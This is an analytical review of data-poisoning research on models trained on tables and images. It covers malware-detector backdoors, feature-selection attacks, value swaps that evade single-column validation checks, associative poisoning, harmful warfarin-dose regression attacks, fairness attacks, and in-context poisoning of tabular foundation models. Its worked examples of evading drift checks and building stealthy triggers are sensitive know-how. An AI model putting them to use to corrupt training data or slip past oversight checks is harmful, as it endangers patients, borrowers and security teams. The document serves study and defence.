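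In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) combine both considerations. Their test-time attack uses SHAP to pick influential features more often, but it also counts changes to those features as larger when looking for the smallest successful edit. It steered between 95% and 100% of cases to a chosen wrong class, across eight models and five datasets. That doesn't show how much the SHAP ranking contributed, which would require comparing the attack with a version that used random or low-ranked features. There is even less evidence on scrutiny. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on test-time attacks and found only one, by Ballet and colleagues, that explicitly examined whether the edited records would look plausible.

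Some of this should carry over to training data. A feature ranking still shows what a model relies on, and a human reviewer may well focus more on income than on minor details. The success rates don't carry over, because a test-time attacker only has to push one record across a fixed decision boundary, whereas a poisoner has to move the boundary despite the influence of all the other training records. Retraining can also change which features are important, as when the decision tree switched from income to years in job.

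Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, derive a formula that shows when importance matters in training. For a linear model with squared error, changing feature j of a record by δⱼ changes that record's gradient by approximately

(wⱼx + reⱼ)δⱼ

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight, x holds all the record's features, r is the prediction minus the label, and eⱼ is a list of zeros except for a 1 in position j. The first term grows with the feature's weight and can affect every weight in the model. The second term depends on how badly the model fits the record and directly affects only the edited feature's weight.

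A small example shows both effects. Five records have a first feature of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), a second feature of (1, −1, 0, −1, 1) and labels of (−2, −1, 1, 1, 2). The model, fitted without a constant, gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. It fits every record exactly except the third, where it predicts 0 and the label is 1. The table shows the effect of adding 0.5 to one value.

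| Value edited | New weight of first feature | New weight of second feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| First feature, fifth record | 0.903 | −0.113 |
| Second feature, fifth record | 1 | 0 |
| First feature, third record | 1.024 | 0 |
| Second feature, third record | 1 | 0.118 |

In the fifth record, which the model fits perfectly, only the edit to the important feature has any effect. In the third record, editing the ignored feature has more effect than editing the important one, because it creates a false pattern that lets the model fit a label it otherwise couldn't. A poisoner who always edits the most important features would miss this option. The best feature to change depends on the record, so it makes sense to choose them together.

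### Two attacks on malware detectors

Xiao and colleagues attacked feature selection, the step that decides which features a model uses. They tested three methods that fit a linear model while penalising large weights. LASSO penalises the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and drops their features. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights, which shrinks them but usually removes none. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

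The task was to recognise malicious PDF files from how often each of 114 keywords appeared. The researchers trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results over five random splits. The attacker inserted up to 75 extra records, a fifth of the enlarged training set. Each record's label stayed fixed, and the attacker used gradients to choose its keyword counts. LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%, and the other methods' errors rose slightly less. Inserting random copies of training records with flipped labels did far less damage.

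Feature selection broke down sooner. The researchers compared the features with the largest weights before and after the attack, using an index that equals 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. Two sets of 30 features chosen at random from 114 would share about eight. With less than 5% of the training set poisoned, or about 15 inserted records, LASSO's choice of features was already almost random. Ridge regression's choice was more stable, possibly because it spreads weight over more features. The experiment showed that an attacker can disrupt the selection, but not that an attacker can make the model pick particular features, so it does not fully support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that attackers can "completely control" the selection. It is also only indirect evidence about feature edits, because the researchers inserted new records instead of editing existing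 ones.

Severi and colleagues used feature rankings to plant a backdoor. Security companies often train malware detectors on files that the public submits to shared platforms, where antivirus programs label them. The attacker submits harmless files containing a trigger, a particular combination of feature values, and the antivirus programs correctly label them as harmless. A detector trained on these files learns to associate the trigger with harmless files, so the attacker can add it to malware to evade detection. This is a clean-label attack, but it inserts new records instead of editing existing ones.

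To build the trigger, the researchers chose features with SHAP and took values only from existing harmless files. One strategy picks the features with the largest total absolute SHAP values and gives each a value that is common but not strongly associated with either class. This is effective, but the combination soon becomes unlike any real file. A stealthier strategy starts with the feature that most favours a harmless verdict and gives it a value common among harmless files. It then discards every file without that value, uses the remaining files to pick the next feature, and repeats. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of genuine files matched the trigger.

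The main dataset had 600,000 labelled training files with 2,351 features each. Poisoning 1% of these files with an eight-feature trigger made a tree-based detector miss more than 97% of the malware it had previously caught when the trigger was added to that malware. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network was more resistant, still catching about 5% of the triggered malware with a 32-feature trigger, but less than 1% with a 128-feature trigger.

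Severi (2024) extended the approach to network traffic in a later thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*. One version fixes the values of the most important fields and then generates the remaining fields to be consistent with them.

### How much the attacker needs to know

Severi and colleagues also tested the attack with less and less information available to the attacker. Every attack in the table poisons 1% of the training data for the tree-based detector, which would have caught all of the malware without the attack. "Editable" features are the 17 that the researchers' tool could change in any Windows program without breaking it.

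| What the attacker has | Features in the trigger | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model and all the training data | 8, of any kind | under 3% |
| A surrogate model | 16, of any kind | about 18% |
| Only answers to queries | editable only | 45% |
| A surrogate model | editable only | 55% |
| A surrogate trained on 20% of the data | editable only | about 89% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers also changed the method of choosing the trigger. The last row uses the stealthier strategy, and raising the poisoned share to 4% reduced the share of malware still caught to about 60%. Having less data did little by itself to weaken the attack. When the attacker could edit any feature and knew the type of model, a trigger planned on 20% of the data worked nearly as well as one planned on all of it. Xiao and colleagues likewise found no substantial difference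 when their attacker used 300 similar files instead of the real training set, although that attacker knew the selection method and the full list of features. A surrogate seems to be good enough when it closely resembles the victim's model, but a poor match can make the attack much less effective.

An attacker with data but no model can still rank features using correlations and class averages. Ranking records by influence requires a model, so the attacker has to train a surrogate. An attacker without the victim's actual records can't rank them and can only plan new ones to insert.

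At a bank, an insider such as a database administrator might be able to see the loan data, find out how the model works and edit stored incomes. This is the most realistic case of an attacker with full knowledge, and the one in which the attacker could make exactly the edits that the influence calculation identifies. The same access might also let the insider change labels, which would often be easier.

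A data supplier has less choice of features but can reach many records. For example, a credit bureau that provides the debt column could alter thousands of debts before the lender receives them, but it couldn't alter incomes or years in job, so it would only choose which records to alter. If the bureau also holds repayment histories, it could train a reasonable surrogate, though it may not know which other columns the lender uses.

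Outside contributors usually know the least and can normally only add records. They may be able to query a model already in use, as in the third row of the table, but the attack affects a later model, so it works only if the developer retrains on new data and keeps a similar design. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tests an attacker who knows nothing about the malware detector. The attacker makes small changes to files so that antivirus software mislabels them, then waits for developers to train on them. This is not a clean-label attack because the labels end up wrong, even though the attacker edits only the files. The evaluation assumes that the victim collects the submitted files, which an outsider can't guarantee.

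## Why do routine data checks miss such edits?

Organisations that retrain models often run automatic checks on new data first. Most of these checks examine one column at a time, and an attacker can do considerable damage without changing any column's overall distribution. Some tools can also compare columns, but someone has to decide which columns to compare and what relationship to expect between them.

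### What the tools test

TensorFlow is Google's open-source machine-learning project, and its checking tool is TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV). As TensorFlow (2018) explained when introducing it, the tool compares statistics about a dataset with a schema, which describes what each column should contain, and with statistics from earlier versions of the data. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, describe Deequ, a tool from Amazon with which engineers write "unit tests" for data, much as programmers write small automatic tests for code. Great Expectations, another open-source tool, works on similar lines. The standard checks would catch mistakes like these in the loan table:

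| Check | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|
| Type | An income stored as the text "41k" |
| Range | A debt of −8 |
| Missing values | A month of loans with no debts recorded |
| Uniqueness | The same loan entered twice |
| Number of records | Half a day's loans lost in transfer |
| Drift in one column | Incomes recorded by the month instead of by the year |

In a table of realistic size, changing D's income from 41 to 58 would pass all of them.

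Drift checks come closest to catching an attacker, because they compare a column's whole distribution with an earlier one. According to the list of anomalies that TensorFlow publishes, TFDV can compare the share of each value in a text column, or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two histograms, for numbers. Two other measures are common in industry. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap, at any value, between the shares of the two samples that lie at or below that value. The population stability index (PSI) divides the column into bins and adds up

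PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the new and old data in bin i. Analysts often treat a PSI below 0.1 as harmless.

Neither the KS statistic nor the PSI reacts much to a few edits. Changing 100 values in a column of 10,000 can move the KS statistic by at most 0.01, however far each value moves. When an analyst compares two samples of 10,000, the usual threshold for a significant difference is about 0.019, so the edits could trigger an alarm only if the samples already differed by about 0.009 or more by chance. For the PSI, suppose ten bins each hold a tenth of the records. Moving 1% of all records from one bin to another gives a PSI of 0.002. An attacker would have to move about 6.5% to reach 0.1, and edits that keep a value within its bin don't change the PSI.

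TFDV's list contains no test of how two ordinary features vary together. Its few checks that link columns apply to features stored in two parts, such as a value and its weight, and confirm only that the parts match in length or that none is missing. Deequ lets an engineer set limits on the correlation between two columns, or on their mutual information, which measures how much one column reveals about the other. It can also train a small model to predict one column from others and raise an alarm if the predictions become too inaccurate. In an example by Schelter and colleagues, the model must predict a customer's country from their city and postcode with 99% precision. An attacker could still change a few countries in a large table without pushing the precision below 99%.

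The engineer has to name the columns for each of these checks. Deequ can suggest checks automatically, but it bases them on statistics for single columns. Schelter and colleagues acknowledge that more complex profiling would help, but explain that the system has to handle terabyte-sized tables with several billion rows.

Designers built routine data-checking tools mainly to catch accidents. Schelter and colleagues list software bugs, lost data, redeployed services and changes in what a column means. AWS's *Test data quality at scale with Deequ* gives the example of missing values that crash a production system. The research literature also treats data errors mainly as accidents. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) warns that errors in the input data can cancel out gains in speed and accuracy. *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*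 (Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues) notes that even subtle changes can make a model behave unpredictably.

Checks on single columns are good at catching accidental errors, because a bug or a change of units usually affects many rows in the same way, which shows up in the column's statistics. An attacker can choose which rows to change and make edits that offset each other in those statistics.

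### Exchanging two values

The five-record example, with its slope of 1, shows how edits can offset each other completely. Suppose an attacker exchanges the feature values 0 and 2 between their rows:

| Record | x before | x after | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The column still holds the same five numbers, so its type, range, mean, variance and number of distinct values are unchanged. The KS statistic, the PSI and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are all zero because they depend only on which values occur and how often. But Σxy has fallen from 10 to 6 while Σx² is still 10, so the slope has fallen from 1 to 0.6. A check of x against y would expose the exchange, because their correlation has also fallen from 1 to 0.6.

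*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* derives the general rule. Exchanging one feature's values between records i and j changes its covariance with y by

−(1/n)(xᵢ − xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)

Exchanging values between two records does the most damage when the records are far apart in both x and y. Exchanging the neighbouring values 1 and 2 only lowers the slope to 0.9, while exchanging −2 and 2 reverses it to −0.6.

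In a large table, the effect again depends on the share of rows edited. With a thousand copies of the five records, one exchange of 0 and 2 lowers the slope by only 0.0004. Suppose a large dataset has a bell-shaped feature x and a label equal to x. If the attacker picks 5% of the rows at random and reverses the order of their x values, so that the highest goes to the row that had the lowest and so on, the slope falls from 1 to about 0.9. If the attacker instead uses the 2.5% of rows with the highest x values and the 2.5% with the lowest, it falls to about 0.44. Those records would look strange to a reader, because the poorest borrowers would now be listed with the highest incomes. The attacker can hide the edits completely from checks on the column, but may have to make them more visible in individual rows to have a larger effect.

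Swaps between more similar people are more plausible. If B and D in the loan table swap incomes, B has repaid on an income of 41 thousand and D has failed to repay on 55 thousand, and neither record looks unusual. The average income falls from 55 to about 50 thousand among those who repaid, and rises from about 35 to 40 thousand among those who did not repay. The gap between the groups almost halves, but the income column still contains the same values.

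Schelter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy, which helps explain why such a record passes. A value is syntactically accurate if it is permissible for its column, and semantically accurate if it is true. In their example, "blue" is a permissible colour for a product that is actually red. D's new income is also permissible, and to find out that it is false, the lender needs information from outside the table, such as a payslip.

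### Associative poisoning

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* develops this idea into a general attack on generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Its experiments use image generators. The attacker wants to change how often two features occur together in the generated images without changing how often each occurs individually.

In the simplest case, two features are each present (1) or absent (0), and their four combinations form a 2×2 table. The attacker adds an amount ε to the shares of records with both features and with neither, and subtracts ε from the shares with only one. For example, suppose 1,000 records are split evenly over the four cells. The attacker adds feature 2 to 50 records that have only feature 1, and removes feature 2 from 50 records that have only feature 2.

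| | Feature 2 absent | Feature 2 present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 absent | 250 → 300 | 250 → 200 | 500 |
| Feature 1 present | 250 → 200 | 250 → 300 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Every row and every column of the table contains one cell that gains ε and one that loses it, so the marginal distributions stay the same. The correlation, however, rises by ε divided by the square root of the product of the four marginal shares. Here ε is 0.05, each marginal share is 0.5 and the square root is 0.25, so altering one feature in a tenth of the records raises the correlation from 0 to 0.2. An attacker can also use this method to erase a real association by choosing ε to bring the correlation to zero.

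The study ranks attacks by what information about the clean data a simple detector would need to detect them. N is the number of records and M is the number of features.

| Level | What the attack changes | What the detector needs to know | Computing time grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of records | The original number | N |
| 1 | The distribution of one feature | Every marginal distribution | N × M |
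| 2 | How two features occur together | The joint distribution of every pair | N × M² |

Associative poisoning is a level 2 attack. Most of the standard checks operate at levels 0 and 1.

The researchers tested the attack on CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, and Recipe1M, which contains food photographs with ingredient lists. They trained two kinds of generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, with ten clean and ten poisoned models for each comparison. Automatic classifiers then labeled the features that appeared in the generated images.

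| Pair of features | Generator | Correlation, clean models | Correlation, poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

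All six increases were statistically significant, though the one for olive oil and eggs was tiny. None of the individual features became significantly more or less common. The researchers describe the image quality scores as nearly identical, but their own tests showed a significant difference in three of the six comparisons. The poisoned models scored worse in two and better in one. The researchers reasonably reply that a real victim would have no clean models for comparison.

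Attacks on continuous features worked less well. The researchers tried to strengthen or weaken the correlations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in each portrait. Only one of six attacks on the GAN had a significant effect. On the diffusion model, an attempt to strengthen the link between green and blue weakened it instead. The attack also shifted the average of both colours, so it was not hidden.

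These experiments are not direct evidence on small feature edits, because the researchers replaced many whole images with others that had the desired combination of features. Their worked example for cheekbones and sex replaces 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58%. In a separate test on mouths and lipstick, where the attacker controlled only part of the dataset, the effect was significant when that part was 10% or more, but not at 5%. The researchers suggest that the attack would extend to classifiers and regression models, but they didn't test this.

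### Could a defender check every pair?

The computation needed for a level 2 detector grows with the square of the number of features, according to the study's own formula, N × M². This doesn't support the study's claim that such a detector is infeasible in practice because the computation grows "exponentially with the number of features". A table with 100 columns has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of columns. With a million rows, calculating every correlation takes about five billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The malware dataset that Severi and colleagues poisoned has 2,351 features, which make only about 2.8 million pairs. The countermeasure that the study proposes also begins by calculating the association between every pair of labelled features.

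For linear regression, checking every pair of columns would be enough in principle. The fitted weights depend only on the columns' means and variances and on the correlations between pairs, counting the label as a column, so any edit that changes the weights must change at least one of these numbers. Decision trees and neural networks can also learn from combinations of three or more features, which an attacker can alter while leaving every pairwise relationship unchanged. A table of 100 columns has 161,700 sets of three, and the number grows rapidly with set size, so the claim of exponential growth is reasonable for a detector that must cover combinations of every size.

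Checking each feature only against the label takes less work. This would expose the exchange between B and D, but not exchanges between borrowers with the same label. If an attacker exchanges incomes only among people who repaid, the income distribution for each label stays the same, but the relationship between income and debt changes, and so will a model that uses both features. Suppose two features have the same spread as the label, are uncorrelated with each other, and each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label. A linear model gives each a weight of 0.5. If an attacker raises the correlation between the two features to 0.2 and changes nothing else, both weights fall to about 0.42.

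Images are much harder to check than tables because they have no fixed list of features. A defender could compare the attributes that come with CelebA, such as lipstick and high cheekbones. But an attacker might link hats to brick walls, and a defender without labels for either can't measure how often they occur together. Comparing individual pixels wouldn't help, since a hat can appear anywhere in the picture. The claim that such checks are infeasible is therefore far more convincing for images than for tables.

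The bigger difficulty with tables is deciding which results are suspicious. If a defender tests 4,950 pairs at the usual 5% significance level, the tests will flag about 250 of them even if nobody has altered the data. The standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00001. The check then flags a correlation only if it changes by about 4.4 standard errors or more. Suppose the defender in the 1,000-record example compares the altered table with a clean sample of another 1,000 records. The change from 0 to 0.2 is about 4.5 standard errors, so the check would miss it nearly half the time. With 10,000 records in each sample, the check would almost always detect that change, but it would usually miss a change of 0.04, which an attacker can produce by editing only 2% of the records.

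Real data also change for ordinary reasons. Incomes rise, lenders enter new markets, and a correlation that held last year may not hold this year. Some datasets would fail even basic checks without any attack. While preparing a public network traffic dataset for their experiments, Nassiri and colleagues found that about 41% of its 1.8 million rows were exact duplicates.

Engineers who receive too many false alarms will raise the thresholds or stop investigating. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested a validation method they developed at a large technology company. It improved precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem, by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier method. Precision can't exceed 100%, so more than half of the earlier method's alarms must have been false in at least part of the trial. The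 study concerned faulty data, not poisoning, but a team that raises its thresholds to avoid false alarms also makes an attacker's edits harder to detect.

A defender also needs a clean reference. A correlation of 0.2 between income and debt might be natural, and nothing in the altered table shows that it was 0 before the edit. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* suggests flagging the feature pairs with the most extreme associations, but notes that some harmless associations may be stronger than the malicious one. It recommends a small trusted dataset or a short expert review to help tell them apart.

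### Altered references

The data used as a reference for these checks may already be poisoned. According to TensorFlow's guide, TFDV can create a schema automatically by examining the data. If an attacker has already edited those data, the edited values will count as normal under the schema. Deequ's automatic suggestions have the same weakness because they base rules for future data on a column's observed range or set of values. Schelter and colleagues expect a person to review the suggestions, but a reviewer who sees only plausible limits has no reason to reject them. A test set drawn from the altered table is no more reliable as a reference.

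Checks that compare each version of the data with the previous one can miss gradual changes. If an attacker who controls the income feed raises every stored income by 1% a month, each monthly comparison shows only a 1% difference, apart from normal variation. After a year, the incomes are almost 13% too high. Comparing each month with a fixed, trusted version would reveal the trend, though the lender would still have to distinguish it from genuine wage growth.

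TFDV's check for training-serving skew offers some protection because it compares the training data with the inputs the model receives in use. An attacker who has altered only the stored records can't hide the difference between the incomes in them and those that new applicants declare. But like the drift check, the skew check compares one column at a time, so it wouldn't detect values swapped between rows.

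### Edits smaller than measurement error

If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, nobody can tell whether a reading 0.3 degrees too high was altered or is just imprecise. The same is true of a small error in an income that applicants round to the nearest thousand. An attacker can keep every edit within that margin and still change the model by choosing the direction of each one.

The direction of the edits also determines whether a drift check will detect them. In an earlier example, moving every value of a bell-shaped feature a tenth of a standard deviation away from the mean lowered the slope by about 8%. The same edits widen the column's spread by about 8% and produce a KS statistic of 0.04, well above the threshold of 0.019 for two samples of 10,000. A routine drift check would probably catch this attack, even though no single edit is suspicious.

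A more careful attacker can do the same damage while barely changing the feature's distribution. Suppose the label equals the feature plus random noise with the same standard deviation, so the records are scattered around a line with slope 1. The attacker moves each feature value by a tenth of a standard deviation, down if the record lies above the line and up if it lies below. These edits reduce the fitted slope to about 0.91. Because records lie above and below the line at every feature value, the increases and decreases nearly cancel out within the column. Its standard deviation grows by only 0.5%, and the KS statistic is about 0.001.

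The correlation between feature and label falls from 0.71 to 0.65. A check of that correlation would easily detect the drop with 10,000 records and a clean reference. The attacker also has to alter every record, so this method suits someone who controls a whole column, such as a data supplier, better than someone who can edit only a few rows.

### Rules linking columns

Engineers can also write rules about which combinations of values are possible. With Deequ, they can require that one column always be less than another, or that every record meeting one condition also meet a second. In an example from Schelter and colleagues, every product in a shop's T-shirt category must have size S, M or L. A lender might require that nobody has held a job for more years than they have been alive, or that a borrower with no loans has no debt.

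Rules that compare columns catch careless edits. An attacker who raises years in job to 30 without checking the borrower's age will eventually produce a 25-year-old with 30 years' experience. Range limits, which check one column at a time, would flag the 10-standard-deviation backdoor trigger that Nassiri and colleagues tested, but usually not their smallest one. Both versions of that attack also changed labels.

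The rules exclude only impossible records, so they miss the edits in this section, which produce false but possible ones. Raising B's debt from 12 to 14 thousand breaks no sensible rule, and neither does swapping the incomes of B and D. A lender could tighten the rules, for instance by rejecting any debt above a third of income, but that would also reject D's and E's true records.

An attacker can build the rules into the search for edits instead of checking them by hand. Nassiri and colleagues describe earlier test-time attacks that do this, including CaFA, which accounts for a database's integrity constraints, and FENCE, which models the dependencies between features. Both alter a model's inputs, not its training data, but a poisoner could restrict the search in the same way if they know the rules or can infer them from the data.

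## What damage has been measured in models trained on tables?

Researchers have badly damaged models trained on medical, credit and network-traffic tables, but usually by inserting rows or changing labels. The clearest exception is a variant of Tabdoor, a backdoor attack on tables, that changes feature values but no labels. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) count only a few earlier studies of tabular backdoors of any kind. Most of the evidence about feature edits is therefore indirect, and its value depends on whether an attacker could have done the same damage by changing features alone.

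### Drug doses, interest rates and house prices

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked linear regression models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each dataset and used a third of them for training. The attacker then inserted extra rows, which made up at most 20% of the enlarged training set. The features and response (the numerical equivalent of a label) in these rows could take any value within the normal range of the data. The attack left existing records unchanged, so it is an insertion attack, like the later regression attacks by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues.

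The table shows how much patients' predicted warfarin doses changed when a fifth of the training set was poisoned.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) | Dose changed by at least (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.20% | 31.54% |
| 75% | 93.49% | 87.50% |
| 50% | 139.31% | 150.99% |
| 25% | 224.08% | 274.18% |
| 10% | 358.89% | 459.63% |

The paper's introduction and summary describe some of these figures as averages, but its table gives quantiles. For instance, the dose changed by at least 93.49% for three-quarters of patients. A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so changes above that must be overdoses, unless the model predicted negative doses. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and an increase of 139.31% would raise it to about 72 mg. With 8% of the training set poisoned, the dose still changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. *Data Poisoning Attacks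 on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested warfarin dosing again with only 2% poison samples and counted the patients whose predicted dose was still acceptable, which measures medical harm more directly.

On the other datasets, Jagielski and colleagues measured the mean squared error, with responses scaled from 0 to 1. For LASSO on house prices, the strongest attack raised it to 0.369, or a typical error of about 61% of the price range. On loans, the highest mean squared error was 0.0376, or a typical error of about 19% of the range of interest rates. The researchers suggest that the attacks did less damage on loans because a linear model fitted that data poorly to begin with. When the genuine records already lie far from the fitted line, an attacker can't place false ones much further away.

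The attack copied genuine records, gave the copies false responses, and then used gradients to make them more damaging. In some runs the gradient step could change only the features, and in others it could change both the features and the response. The next table compares the two settings for LASSO with 20% poisoning, when the attacker tried to maximise the error on the training data.

| False response at the start | Values the attack then adjusted | Error, loans | Error, houses |
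|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed (0.3 becomes 0.7) | Features | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Reversed (0.3 becomes 0.7) | Features and response | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| Opposite extreme (0.3 becomes 1) | Features | 0.033 | 0.172 |
| Opposite extreme (0.3 becomes 1) | Features and response | 0.032 | 0.172 |

Adjusting the response as well as the features made almost no difference in these like-for-like runs, although Jagielski and colleagues conclude that adjusting both is the most effective approach. Starting from a more extreme response mattered far more, tripling the error on house prices. The 0.369 came from an attack that adjusted both and aimed to maximise the error on separate validation records. The published comparison has no features-only run with that aim on house prices, so it doesn't show how much adjusting the response contributed.

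Even the features-only runs are not feature poisoning, because every inserted row began with a false response. They show that an attacker who starts with a false response can gain little by fine-tuning that response, but they do not measure how much damage the features could do when the response is true.

### Tying a protected attribute to the outcome

An attacker may want a model to favour one group of people over another. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, show how inserted rows can do this to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as unrelated to one another once the label is known. For each possible label y, it calculates

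score(y) = P(y) × P(s | y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y) × …

and predicts the label with the higher score. P(y) is the share of training records with that label, s is the person's group, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the other features. P(s | y) is the share of records with label y that belong to group s, and the remaining factors work the same way.

The attacker inserts rows in which the label always matches the group, "yes" for the favoured group and "no" for the other. The remaining features take random values from the same distribution for both labels. These rows make the group a better guide to the label and every other feature a worse one. The attacker also balances the "yes" and "no" records so that P(y) is the same for both labels. Chan and Tong prove that, with enough such rows, the prediction depends on the group alone.

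For example, suppose a lender has records of 100 loans, half of which were repaid. Men took out 30 of the repaid loans and 20 of the others, and women took out the rest. The only other feature is whether the borrower had a steady job. Of those who repaid, 40 had one, and of those who did not, 10 did. For a woman with a steady job, the ratio of the model's "yes" score to its "no" score is (20/30) × (40/10), or about 2.7, so the model approves her. The attacker then adds records of 50 men who repaid and 50 women who did not, and gives half of each group a steady job. The woman's ratio falls to (20/80) × (65/35), or about 0.46, and the model refuses her. For a man without a steady job, the ratio rises from 0.375 to about 2.2. The model now approves every man and refuses every woman, with or without a steady job.

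The attack takes more than 40 inserted rows for 100 genuine ones, and it reduces the model's accuracy on the original 100 loans from 80% to 60%.

An attacker who could edit stored records could reach the same result without inserting rows or changing labels. Suppose the attacker relabels 11 women who repaid as men, and 11 men who did not repay as women. The ratio for a woman with a steady job falls to (9/41) × 4, or about 0.88, and the model again approves every man and refuses every woman. The table still has the same numbers of men, women and repaid loans, so checks on single columns would not detect the edits. Chan and Tong tested only inserted rows, but the arithmetic of naive Bayes doesn't depend on how the counts were falsified.

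The experiments used a more efficient method. The attacker trains a surrogate model, finds genuine records where its prediction does not match the person's group, and inserts copies with labels that do match. The attacker then retrains the surrogate and repeats these steps. The copies have realistic features, and in most settings they increased unfairness more than rows with random features did. The experiments therefore measure the effect of inserting rows with chosen labels, and the features mainly determine which records the attacker copies.

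The datasets covered credit in Germany, drug use, and reoffending (COMPAS), with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows changes in percentage points when the attacker doubled the dataset's size by inserting rows. The "gap" is the difference between the two groups' shares of positive predictions.

| Model | Credit: gap | Credit: accuracy | Drug use: gap | Drug use: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accuracy |
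|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | +27.3 | −41.0 | +77.6 | −40.5 | +77.6 | −41.9 |
| Logistic regression | +78.2 | −23.5 | +78.7 | −24.4 | +76.8 | −28.1 |
| Decision tree | +63.7 | −21.5 | +57.5 | −20.5 | +77.5 | −30.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | +15.2 | −18.5 | +67.2 | −24.9 | +11.4 | −4.4 |

The increases in unfairness are very large, but these figures don't support the abstract's claim that the attack injects "a small fraction" of data and preserves performance. Half of the final training data was false, and accuracy fell by more than 18 points in all but one case. Anyone who tested the model on clean data would notice the drop. Older attacks did less damage but were harder to notice. On COMPAS, one of them widened the gap for logistic regression by 60.8 points and lowered accuracy by 13.4 points. It failed against the decision tree, where the gap narrowed slightly.

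### Copies of the target

In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested how easily an attacker who can write to a tabular foundation model's context could change one chosen prediction. The tests used 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical features, and contexts of up to 2,400 rows. For each target case, Alparslan replaced one to five random context rows with exact copies of the target that had the wrong label. A control experiment replaced the same rows with the same copies but gave them the true label.

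Alparslan also trained three ordinary models on the poisoned rows: a random forest, which combines many decision trees; CatBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors; and logistic regression. The table counts only targets that the model had predicted correctly without the attack.

| Model | Predictions changed by one copy with the wrong label |
|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% |
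| TabPFN | 65% |
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| CatBoost | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

Three wrongly labelled copies changed nearly every target prediction of the two foundation models. Other predictions hardly changed, so a test of overall performance would not reveal the attack. Copies with the true label changed only one correct prediction across all datasets, models and budgets. In the foundation models, a single such copy corrected about four-fifths of the predictions that had been wrong. The copies in the two experiments had identical features, so the wrong labels caused the damage.

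The random forest's result is expected, given how forests work. By default, each tree trains on a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time. A tree that keeps splitting until each group contains only one label will give an exact copy of a training row that row's label, so most of the trees repeat the false label. In logistic regression, all records share the same weights, and one row out of thousands barely affects them.

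TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote among the context rows. When a single false copy changed the prediction, it held only 31% of the vote on average. Genuine rows of the wrong class held another 45%, up from about 11% before the attack, so the copy changed the prediction partly by increasing the weight of other rows. Most targets whose predictions did not change even with five copies had a genuine duplicate with the true label in the context.

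A feature poisoner could create the same false rows without changing a label. Alparslan chose the rows to replace at random, so some already had the wrong label and only their features changed. An attacker could deliberately pick such rows and overwrite their features with the target's, much as repaid loans were made to resemble applicant G's in the earlier example. Training uses only the finished row, so it makes no difference whether the label or the features were falsified. But the attacker would have to overwrite every feature in the row, so the experiment provides little evidence about small edits.

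The false rows are ordinary training data for a random forest, but for a foundation model they are the borderline case described earlier, because they affect the next prediction without any retraining. The attacker can then delete them, so the evidence may be gone from the table by the time the lender investigates a wrong approval.

The study provides little evidence about fraud in particular, because its card-transaction dataset had so few cases of the rarer class that only five could serve as targets.

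### Backdoors

In their context-poisoning study, Nassiri and colleagues tested a backdoor in network traffic data. The attacker put a trigger on some context rows and labelled them as harmless. With 10 such rows in a context of 2,000, the trigger made TabPFN classify 95.9% of malicious traffic as harmless on one dataset and all of it on the other. For TabICL the figure was 99.7% on both. On the first dataset, accuracy on ordinary traffic was still above 99.8% when the attacker altered a fifth of the context. The backdoor had no effect on XGBoost, a tree-based model, but the researchers had trained it on clean data, so this doesn't show that XGBoost is resistant.

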